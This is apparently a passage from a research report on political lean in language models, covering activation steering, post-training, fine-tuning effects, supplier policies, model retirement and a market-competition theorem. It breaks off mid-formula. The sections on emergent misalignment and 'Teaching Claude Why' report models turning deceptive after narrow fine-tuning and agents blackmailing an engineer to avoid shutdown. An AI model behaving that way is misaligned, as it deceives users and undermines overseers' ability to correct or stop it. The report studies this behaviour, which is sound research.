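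The model's answers to some questions without an obvious political side also changed. When asked for the best places in America to move to, it listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa after a push to the right. Its advice on buying a car or heating a home hardly changed.

However, the direction gives only crude control over the model's partisanship. Pushing the model either left or right along it produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, a push to the right produced a complaint about "a power grab by Trump". With the partisan part removed, the model wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders but still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore what the experiment removed.

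Tam changed the activations directly, but a system prompt that describes a conservative character probably moves them in a similar way.

### The same model before and after post-training

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally writes balanced answers. To study what post-training had done to the model's partisan material, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the pretrained and post-trained versions and compared their scores at layer 18. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the pretrained model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the post-trained model.

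The texts differed in the same way. The pretrained model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank. It continued "The ACLU fights for" as the civil liberties group, in the first person plural. The post-trained model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions. The two versions gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

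Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, so the pretrained model's scores are a better guide to how much its activations vary than to which party they favour. Even in the post-trained model, nearly all the scores were slightly on the Republican side, although the answers were balanced. About two-thirds of the average score came from a constant that reflects the congressional tweets. Most of what Tam could trace to individual features came from one that responds to numbered points and formal citations, so a partisan score can partly measure formatting. That style was more common among the Republican tweets that activated the feature most.

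Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks h down into a small number of active "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. Five of the features responded mostly to recognisable party talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive arguments about abortion and guns. These five were occasionally active in the pretrained model, but in the post-trained model they were all at zero on all 84 sentences.

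Tam then artificially activated some of the features. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the pretrained model wrote that federal diversity programmes were "a joke", while the post-trained model kept describing what the programmes were designed to do. The intervention changed both models' partisan scores by the same amount, but only the pretrained model's text became more partisan.

Post-training seems to have made the model much less responsive to partisan signals, though a large enough signal still affects its output. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place and severs its connection to the output. "Severs" is too strong, because the earlier experiments produced plenty of partisan text from this same post-trained model by pushing along the full direction. At the strongest setting in the second study, single features moved the score by at most about 1.5,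 while the full direction moved it by 12.

### How a neutral model can score as a strong Democrat

Another comparison of models before and after post-training seems to contradict Tam's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, an American voter survey. The models had to answer "support" or "oppose", and the researchers placed them on the same scale as the survey's 60,000 respondents.

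The three pretrained models were mostly near the centre. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Qwen moved 3.4 points and Falcon moved 2.9. Llama moved only 1.0 because its pretrained version was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. The 2024 questions gave similar results.

Post-training also made the answers more uniform. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is

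4p(1 − p)

The median voter's variance was 0.79, which corresponds to a split of about 27 to 73. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 19 to 81. The pretrained models gave an almost even mix of conservative and liberal answers, while the post-trained models were about as one-sided as strong partisans.

One study finds that post-training makes a model neutral, and the other finds that it makes a model liberal. Both can be right, because Tam let the models finish a sentence freely, while Aldahoul and colleagues made them choose a side. A pretrained model continues a text in whatever political voice the text suggests, so its individual answers can be strongly partisan and still average out near the centre. A post-trained model usually gives both sides, but a test with two options does not allow that answer and measures what the model does instead.

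Suppose a post-trained model is asked an open-ended question about taxing the wealthy. It gives both sides 90% of the time, supports the tax 8% of the time and opposes it 2% of the time. Almost anyone would call it balanced. If a questionnaire doesn't allow balanced answers and the other two answers keep their 4-to-1 ratio, the model supports the tax 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a weak preference that rarely appears in open-ended answers can dominate questionnaire results.

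Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forcing models to choose an answer. Another test by Aldahoul and colleagues makes it unlikely that this is the full explanation. They took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations, put them to five newer models without restricting the answers, and had three other language models classify the results. Most answers were neutral, and the rest leaned left overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were 79.6% neutral, 17.6% liberal and 2.8% conservative. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 64.4%, 29.6% and 6.0%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest share of conservative answers, at 13.4%, but 20.4% of its answers were liberal. The classifying models agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

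Post-training may not always be the source of the lean. The pretrained version of OLMo 3, as described earlier, already leaned left on policy. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put models through role-plays about subjects such as unions and sanctuary cities, and a model labeled "Qwen Base" scored almost exactly as liberal as "Qwen-IT" (25.7 and 26.1 on a scale from −100 to 100). The comparison may not be clean, because a purely pretrained model would struggle to follow a four-stage role-play. Still, three model families are too few to settle the question for the whole industry.

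These findings complicate Petri's image of the conservative prompt as a costume over the real chatbot. Tam's title applies much the same image to the neutral assistant. The pretrained model can produce many political voices and has no settled one. Its maker trained it to use the balanced voice by default, and the operator uses a prompt to get a different one. The default is more persistent because it is in the weights, but it is no closer to being the model's own opinion.

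### Which outlooks a prompt can produce

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested whether any model can take on any role a prompt gives it. The study used seven open-weight models and 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Each model took the Political Compass test in the role of every person. The researchers then repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description.

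Even when the descriptions had no political label, they spread the models' answers across the political map, though most stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. Llama 3.1 70B's answers covered 49% of the possible positions, and Qwen 2.5 7B's covered only 14%. An operator who gives a chatbot a job and a biography may therefore also change its politics.

The right-authoritarian label worked on every model. It moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.7 points right and 7.2 points towards authority, on axes that run from −10 to 10. The left-libertarian label was less reliable. All seven models became more libertarian on social questions, but three of the four small ones moved right on economics. Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.8 points right when told to be left-libertarian, and only 1.6 when told to be right-authoritarian. It may have taken "libertarian" in its American free-market sense. All the models with 70 billion or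 more weights followed both labels.

Petri's claim that one can simply instruct any chatbot to take any perspective thus holds better for large models than for small ones. The test was also easy, because the labels name two corners of the Political Compass, and a model whose training data covered the quiz could infer the expected answers. A high score does not show that the model would argue like a conservative about topics the quiz leaves out.

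A prompt can make a chatbot more persuasive, regardless of how much it changes inside the model. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans discuss proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes with a chatbot for three minutes each. In some conversations, a few sentences in the system prompt gently instructed the model to argue for one side. In others, the model was instructed only to stay on topic. Without the instruction to take a side, the models had no detectable effect on people's views, even though the researchers had picked them for their leanings on the topic. Adding that instruction increased the effect by 10.6 percentage points.

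### Two hundred answers about economics

Training can change a model's answers on subjects that the training examples never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) make the most direct comparison with prompting in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers. One set of answers favoured free markets and fiscal restraint, and another favoured the left. All the answers were dry, academic and factually defensible. None mentioned a party or a politician, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

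The researchers then asked about subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, the environment, medicine and holiday plans. A language model rated each answer on a left-right scale from 0 to 100. The right-wing version's answers moved an average of 19 points to the right, and the left-wing version's moved 17 points to the left. Answers to questions with no ideological side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The training also affected answers about literal directions. When asked whether to turn left or right at a fork, or which way to stir, the right-trained model chose the "right" option 54% of the time and the left-trained model 42%, compared with 47% before training.

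For comparison, Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 without further training and put five of the training examples in its system prompt, presented as its own earlier answers. On economics, this produced most of the shift that training had. On other subjects the right-wing examples had little effect, and in general the prompted models shifted less than the trained ones. The researchers also tried describing a character to the model, such as an economist who believes in efficient markets. This changed the tone a great deal, but the underlying ideology changed less coherently.

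This is the best evidence both for Petri's view of prompts and against extending that view to training. In the test of breadth, the prompted model showed a political lean on a narrower range of topics than the fine-tuned model. Rozado's RightWingGPT could not show this, because its training data covered most of American politics. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples, four times each, while the prompted model was given five. A long prompt such as TrueCatholic's charter might affect a wider range of topics than these prompts did.

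Some of the wider effects were ones no respectable operator would want. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model answered that remaining disparities mainly reflect skills and preferences rather than discrimination. A version trained on the same answers in a chattier tone attributed most of the racial gap in IQ scores to genetics. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that nonviolent movements often win only symbolic gains. Fine-tuning on 100 answers expressing a preference for country music raised the score for hard-right content from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

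Ordinary business data had similar effects, so a company could make its chatbot political without intending to. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity-focused human resources consultant, moved the model about 90% as far to the left as the left-wing economics data had.

Some other results were smaller. The right-wing economics answers moved the average for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 by only 4 points, and the left-wing ones moved it by 9. On an established set of opinion questions that can be scored without a judge, GPT-4.1 moved by a few hundredths of a point. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-wing version kept a significant shift in only two of ten subject areas, though the left-wing version kept one in all ten. Operators who mix political examples with general ones, as a careful developer might, can expect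 a narrower lean.

Training a model on a cultural preference does not always shift its politics in a predictable direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, one to favour coastal teams and the other southern ones. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but the two gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions. Both gave less settled answers than the original model, and occasionally radical ones.

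### Emergent misalignment

According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could start to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to what a model's developers intend.

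*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, down to LoRA adapters of rank 1. For a matrix the size of the one in the earlier LoRA example, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers. The content of the training data affects the form of the misalignment. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

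Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data changes a model's behaviour so broadly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the new training erodes the model's earlier alignment. *Follow the Gradient* summarises another explanation, from Soligo and colleagues, that different harmful fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. Such a broad change is easier for the model to learn, and more stable, than a rule that applies only to code.

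The political experiments fit the second kind of explanation better. If fine-tuning only wore away the neutral habits learned in post-training, left-wing and right-wing economics examples should have shifted GPT-4.1 in the same direction, but they shifted it in opposite directions. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers other questions as that person. Fine-tuning may also have worn away some of the neutral habits, since the right-wing version produced more extreme content of both the left-wing and right-wing kinds, with its hard-left score rising from 0.11 to 0.31.

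Prompts seem much less able to produce this effect. When Graham and colleagues put samples of insecure code in the system prompt, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They attribute this to safety training that the prompt could not override.

### When training in values carries over

Even Anthropic, which has far more resources than the makers of most ideological chatbots, has found it hard to reliably give a chatbot deep values through fine-tuning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

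The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But these models still did worse in broader audits than the low rate suggested, so the training had fixed the behaviour in the test more than the underlying problem.

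A less obvious set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced the dilemma and Claude, which had no temptation to act and no tools to act with, gave thoughtful advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%.

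Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably also cut a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This suggests that a list of approved answers is a poor way to teach a chatbot a conservative or Catholic worldview, and that explanations of why those answers are right, applied to situations far from the doctrine itself, should generalize better. That is an extrapolation from tests of honesty and restraint, and nobody has shown that it holds for views on taxes or the sacraments.

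Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. They suggest that under an unfamiliar name the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs, much of it from science fiction. Operators of thin layers almost always give the model a new name and character. If the finding applies to them, a prompt meant to change only the chatbot's opinions could also weaken some of the supplier's training in how to behave.

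Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more pessimistic account of the field. Lindsey, who helps Anthropic study the inside of its models, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which include such a failure alongside the successes, but it suggests that the successes are not yet routine, even for a company that controls every stage of training. Lindsey adds that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to judge from their text alone.

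OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in midtraining, which trains a model on selected documents between pretraining and post-training. Texts about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the texts, but the effect mostly disappeared after reasoning training and did not extend to realistic conversations or tasks. Texts about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference on those realistic tests either. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. The companies used different models and documents, and it is not clear which difference matters.

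What a model learned earlier can determine what it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also working with Anthropic, gave two models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned both on identical examples. The models ended up with different values. Two religious chatbots built on models from different suppliers could therefore be fine-tuned on the same data and still disagree about a question the data did not cover, and neither operator would have an obvious way to see why.

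### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies looked inside a commercial ideological chatbot. Tam worked on one model with 8 billion weights, and the methods require access to activations, which the makers of closed models do not give to outsiders. It is unknown whether Gab's instructions move Arya's activations in a similar direction to the one Tam found, or whether Magisterium AI's library of church documents changes anything besides the passages the model has to work with. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether a conservative or religious product has picked up unintended views on subjects far from its purpose, as GPT-4.1 did from lessons in economics, or whether its new name has weakened its supplier's safety training.

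An operator that runs an open-weight model could repeat Tam's measurements in a few days, with and without its own system prompt. Outsiders could use Graham and colleagues' method, which needs only questions and answers, to compare the chatbot with its underlying model. They would ask both about the product's chosen subjects, then about other subjects such as prisons, holidays and jigsaw puzzles. A lean confined to the chosen subjects would point to a prompt, while one that extended to the others would point to training. This comparison is difficult for Arya because Gab has not clearly identified its underlying model.

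## What the supplier can change or withdraw

An operator that rents its model through an API can suddenly lose access to it. OpenAI reportedly cut off a conservative chatbot called GIPPR in 2023 and a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips in January 2024.

### GIPPR and Dean.Bot

TUSK, a California company that makes a web browser for conservatives, named its chatbot GIPPR after Ronald Reagan, whose nickname was "the Gipper". FOX Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* described it as running on ChatGPT technology and "trained" to be conservative. TUSK more likely used a system prompt, because OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for the models behind ChatGPT. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, published in July 2023, OpenAI was still promising it for later that year.

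About a month after the launch, TUSK announced that OpenAI had forced it to shut GIPPR down. According to FOX Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK said OpenAI had found that the chatbot breached its policies on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". TUSK's chief executive, Jeff Bermant, blamed politics, saying his company had modified GIPPR not to favour "a leftist agenda". OpenAI did not immediately respond to FOX Business, so the only public account is TUSK's. The shutdown date is also unclear, but TUSK (2023) advertised GIPPR in a press release on 22 June.

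The rule TUSK cited seems a poor fit. "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" usually means networks of fake accounts that hide who runs them, and TUSK openly advertised GIPPR as a conservative product. OpenAI may have known something TUSK left out, or it may have applied the rule loosely. Bermant's explanation is also doubtful. Rozado's second RightWingGPT ran on an OpenAI model and was at least as political, yet he offered it on a public website, apparently without objection from OpenAI.

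We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), supported Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running against Joe Biden. It hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which talked with people in an imitation of Phillips's voice. The site carried a notice that the bot was an AI tool and might get things wrong. Matt Krisiloff, one of the super PAC's two founders, had been chief of staff to OpenAI's Sam Altman. The investor Bill Ackman gave the group $1 million, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler.

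On 15 January 2024, eight days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI (2024) set out its election rules. It did not allow applications for political campaigning, because it was still studying how well its tools could persuade individuals, and it did not allow chatbots that pretended to be real people, such as candidates. After The Washington Post asked him about the rules, Krisiloff told the newspaper on Thursday 18 January that he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source models. Late on Friday, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi disabled the bot.

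Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had been "knowingly violating" its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating someone without consent. Delphi apologised and said it had mistakenly believed that the terms allowed the bot. The mistake is plausible, because OpenAI's position had changed. According to a post on its developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, early versions of the rules banned political uses outright. But in 2023 Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that the company objected only to "scaled use".

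According to Krisiloff, the new version of Dean.Bot stayed up until late Friday, when Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension. If the bot was already running on open-source models by then, OpenAI could not have switched it off directly. Delphi also banned political organisations and individuals from its platform, which extended OpenAI's rule to every campaign that might have hired Delphi, whichever model it wanted to use.

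### The rules in late 2026

The main suppliers now differ a good deal on campaigning.

| Supplier | Date of current rules | Campaigning | Imitating a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | No mass campaign messages or public campaign chatbots | Banned |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Banned if it misleads people |
| xAI | 14 August 2026 | No specific rule | Banned if deceptive |
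| Google | 17 December 2024 | No specific rule | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still broadly prohibits "political campaigning" and lobbying. In June, Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that this was stricter than the company's election statement, which objected only to messages produced at scale. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now defines campaigning as producing messages at scale. A candidate's staff may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails in bulk or run a chatbot that talks to voters. The company repeated the ban on mass messaging two weeks before the midterms, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

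Anthropic has changed its rules more. Its 2024 policy, described in *Updating our Usage Policy*, prohibited promoting any "candidate, party, issue, or position". Read literally, that would have ruled out most of the products in this report, including a Catholic assistant that argued against abortion. After users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research and political writing, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed it to deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. By April 2026, the company's own tests counted requests to create campaign content as legitimate, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

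The latest revision, announced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), put the rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the revision also ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

Neither Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) nor SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, has a clause on campaigning. Dean.Bot would still break OpenAI's rules today, but Google or xAI might accept it with its notice to visitors. Perplexity bans use for political campaigns, according to Bernard. The company says it does not see which sources its API customers choose, and it would have trouble enforcing the ban without looking at what they do.

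None of the four policies in the table prohibits a conservative or Christian outlook as such. The risk for operators lies in borderline cases, which the supplier decides. OpenAI counts "implied" advocacy as campaigning. When Brookings asked, Arya rated the Republicans far above the Democrats. If a public chatbot gave such ratings during an election campaign, OpenAI would decide whether it was expressing an opinion or campaigning. The company reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, although operators can appeal.

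Other clauses affect whether an operator must disclose its supplier. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a public chatbot to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not that the AI is Claude. SpaceXSI prohibits customers from making its services appear to be their own, so an operator that ran a chatbot on Grok without saying so would probably be in breach. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for platforms that give other people direct access to its models. Gab, which lists GPT-5.5 among the models on its API, may need that approval.

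### Retirement, replacement and price

Operators lose far more models to routine retirement than to suspension. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI stopped serving the original GPT-3 Davinci, on which Rozado built his first RightWingGPT, and every fine-tune built on it. OpenAI had given six months' notice and advised customers to train replacements on a newer model such as davinci-002. In August 2024, it announced the end of new fine-tuning on davinci-002 too. Customers who rented GPT-3 through Microsoft had until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, so the retirement date depended on the host as well as the maker.

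OpenAI still retires models quickly. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. GPT-4.1, which Graham and colleagues trained on economics questions, will follow on 14 January 2027, along with all its fine-tunes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. It will also stop accepting new training jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, even from existing customers. An operator whose conservative chatbot runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose the ability to train a replacement on that platform eight days before the chatbot shuts down.

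Even system prompts can depend on the supplier. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its servers, but scheduled the feature to close on 30 November 2026. Operators can easily move their prompts into their own software, but they need to see the email about the closure in time.

Sometimes the supplier replaces the model, and the product keeps running but gives different answers. When OpenAI retired Davinci, it automatically sent requests for "davinci" to davinci-002. On 19 November 2026, Databricks, a company that hosts other firms' models, began redirecting requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Databricks makes such a switch only if the new model costs the same and is backwards compatible, meaning that the customer's software will still work, but a model that meets both conditions can still answer political questions differently.

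The same instructions can produce a different chatbot when the supplier replaces the model. In the earlier example about Grok, an instruction that multiplied the odds of a right-leaning answer by 8 raised the share of such answers from 50% to 89%. If a replacement model gives such answers only 20% of the time without the instruction, the same eightfold increase would raise the odds from 0.25 to 2, or a share of 67%. A third of the answers would then contradict the product's stated outlook, although the operator had not changed the instructions. These figures are invented, and a new model might also respond more or less strongly to the prompt.

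OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to the old and new models and compare the answers before switching. Longbeard does this with its own tests of fidelity to church teaching. A company without such a test might learn from its users that the answers have changed.

Operators' dependence on their supplier has so far been mildest on price. In *davinci-002*, OpenAI lists the model at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what the original Davinci cost in 2023. A chatbot handling 10,000 exchanges a day, at 500 tokens each, would have cost $100 a day to run on the old model and $10 on its replacement. But the supplier sets the price and decides when to retire the cheaper option, and a small operator can do little about either except leave.

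### What a downloaded model does and does not solve

Operators can avoid the risks described so far by downloading an open-weight model. Nobody else can suspend, retire or replace their copy, and a fine-tune built on it will work for as long as they have suitable computers. The maker can still attach conditions to its use. Meta's policy for Llama, for example, prohibits creating or promoting disinformation, as Bernard notes. Meta could take an operator to court for breaking its terms.

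The operator still has to run the model somewhere, which is expensive if the model is large. R1 1776 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so it needs at least 17 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice three servers of eight. At the earlier rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that is

24 chips × 24 hours × $2 to $3 = $1,152 to $1,728 a day

At 10,000 questions a day, each answer would cost 12 to 17 cents on rented servers, compared with the one or two cents estimated earlier for a long answer through an API. Renting would break even only at about 60,000 to 170,000 questions a day. Storing the weights in 8 bits would roughly halve the memory needed, but this kind of compression brought back Chinese censorship in the smaller R1 1776.

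An operator can also pay a hosting company that runs the open-weight model for many customers. That is cheaper, but the operator then depends on a supplier again. Open weights would not have helped Gab in 2018, when it lost its hosting company and its domain registrar.

A downloaded model also comes with whatever its maker trained into it. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. An American conservative who wants the best model that nobody can withdraw may have to start from one that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, or that sides with China in a dispute between countries, as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did in Bladon and Bent's test. Perplexity showed that a company can train such refusals away, though the model may become less accurate. The alternative is a somewhat weaker model from an American company such as Meta, Google or OpenAI,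 with the political lean those companies' models tend to have.

Changing a model's political lean takes training examples. The easiest way to get them is to have a model write them, but the suppliers of closed models restrict this. Rozado used OpenAI's models to rephrase or generate many of his examples. OpenAI now forbids using its models' output to prepare training material for models meant as substitutes for its own. A company could argue that a conservative chatbot is a different kind of product, but TUSK's press release called GIPPR a "ChatGPT alternative". Anthropic requires permission for any training on Claude's output. Operators can avoid these terms by having an open-weight model write the examples, as *PoliTune* did with Llama 3 70B.

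A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Retrieval can supply recent news, but the model's reasoning and coding don't improve after the operator downloads it. Few operators could afford to pretrain a successor, so most have to wait for a large developer to release new weights, which no developer is obliged to do. Longbeard was in this position in late 2025, when Magisterium AI ran on what was presumably OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI could not withdraw that model, but it alone would decide whether to release a better version.

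When a better model arrives, the deepest changes to the old one are the hardest to carry over. TrueCatholic's makers say their charter works with any large language model, and a library of church documents can also move to a new one. A LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained on, because it consists of adjustments to that model's weights. The operator has to train a new adapter for each model and check that it has the same effect. In September 2025, TUSK offered GIPPR again, and its *Private Browser For Conservatives Who Value Free Speech Launches LLM AI Tools* (2025) described the chatbot as trained on conservative and right-leaning sources. It is unclear whose model it runs on now.

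## Whether products on shared models give users a real choice of values

Someone who dislikes one chatbot's outlook can switch to another, but both may run on models from the same few suppliers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user who can choose among several providers, none of which shares her values, can do almost as well as with one built to match them. The main condition is that the providers' values differ in ways that offset one another. Products that share an underlying model may not meet this condition.

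### The competition theorem

In the theorem's setting, a user must choose an action, such as a medical treatment, without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI providers know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she should choose. Each provider first commits to a way of answering, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. In the version closest to a consumer market, the user then tries all the AIs and uses only the one that helps her most.

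Suppose a doctor consults AIs funded by rival drug companies. Each AI favours effective treatments but also its sponsor's drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of them. But if every drug company has an AI in the market, the biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' preferences matches the doctor's.

Let u(a, s) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>k</sub> be the same for the k providers. The condition is that there are weights w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>k</sub>, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, for which

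|w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(a, s) + … + w<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. In words, some weighted mix of the providers' preferences comes within ε of the user's own. The theorem then guarantees the user at least V − 2ε in any equilibrium. V is what she would get from an AI built entirely to serve her, and an equilibrium is a state of the market in which no provider can gain by changing only its own AI. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. If ε is 0.5 or more, the guarantee is empty, because she could never lose more than 1 anyway.

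To prove this by contradiction, suppose the user gets less than V − 2ε. Any provider could then win her over by offering the ideal AI. In an equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one, and the same is true of any weighted average of their preferences. But one such average is within ε of the user's preferences, apart from the constant. The user therefore can't prefer the ideal outcome by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. She never has to mix the providers' answers herself, since the weights are only used to show that the providers cannot all gain by steering her the same way.

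Opposing biases are not enough if the providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. She knows that two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and her interests are the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. If each lawyer ignores the other when planning, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty, and the defence lawyer says "innocent" for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3 points, but she would get the full 2 if the lawyers responded to each other. Makers of ideological chatbots may be closer to the lawyers who ignore each other, since Gab and Longbeard probably compete for few of the same customers.

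Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that the market is in equilibrium and the user gets the most out of each AI and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. The analysis may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the providers in the theorem care only about what the user does. Real operators also want her subscription, which gives them another reason to serve her.

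However, the proof also assumes that every provider can offer the ideal AI, and an operator that only adds a prompt may be unable to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most complied, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. That refusal protects users, but a supplier's training can also interfere with harmless uses, as Longbeard found with PaLM.

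### A user the shared model cannot reach

Prompts can change a product's stated politics without changing the habits it inherits from a shared model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let x be a product's stated politics, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and let y be an inherited habit, such as how readily it lectures the user, from −1 (hardly ever) to 1 (constantly). If three operators give the same model a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing prompt, their products might be at (−1, 0.6), (0, 0.6) and (1, 0.6).

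Any weighted mix of these products also has a y of 0.6, so together they cover only a line. A user at (0.3, −0.2), who is slightly right of centre and dislikes being lectured, is 0.8 from the nearest point on that line. More products on the same model would not get any closer to her unless they lectured less.

Now add a provider at (0, −1) that trained its own model independently. Weights of 0.1 on the left-wing product, 0.4 on the right-wing one and 0.5 on the new one give

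x = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

y = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2

which matches the user exactly. The new provider is no nearer to her than the centrist product was, at 0.85 in both cases. It helps because it errs in the opposite direction. (The theorem also allows weights that don't add up to 1. Without the new provider, that would cut the distance from 0.8 to about 0.33 but no further, because no mix of positive y values gives a negative one.)

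Collina and colleagues offer a reason to expect real markets to meet the condition. If every developer aims at the user's values and misses at random, the errors tend to cancel out as the number of developers grows. With ten possible actions, ten possible sets of facts and an ε of 0.1, their formula requires 415 models for 95% confidence. It also requires independent errors. When errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging k models reduces the error only as much as averaging

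k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

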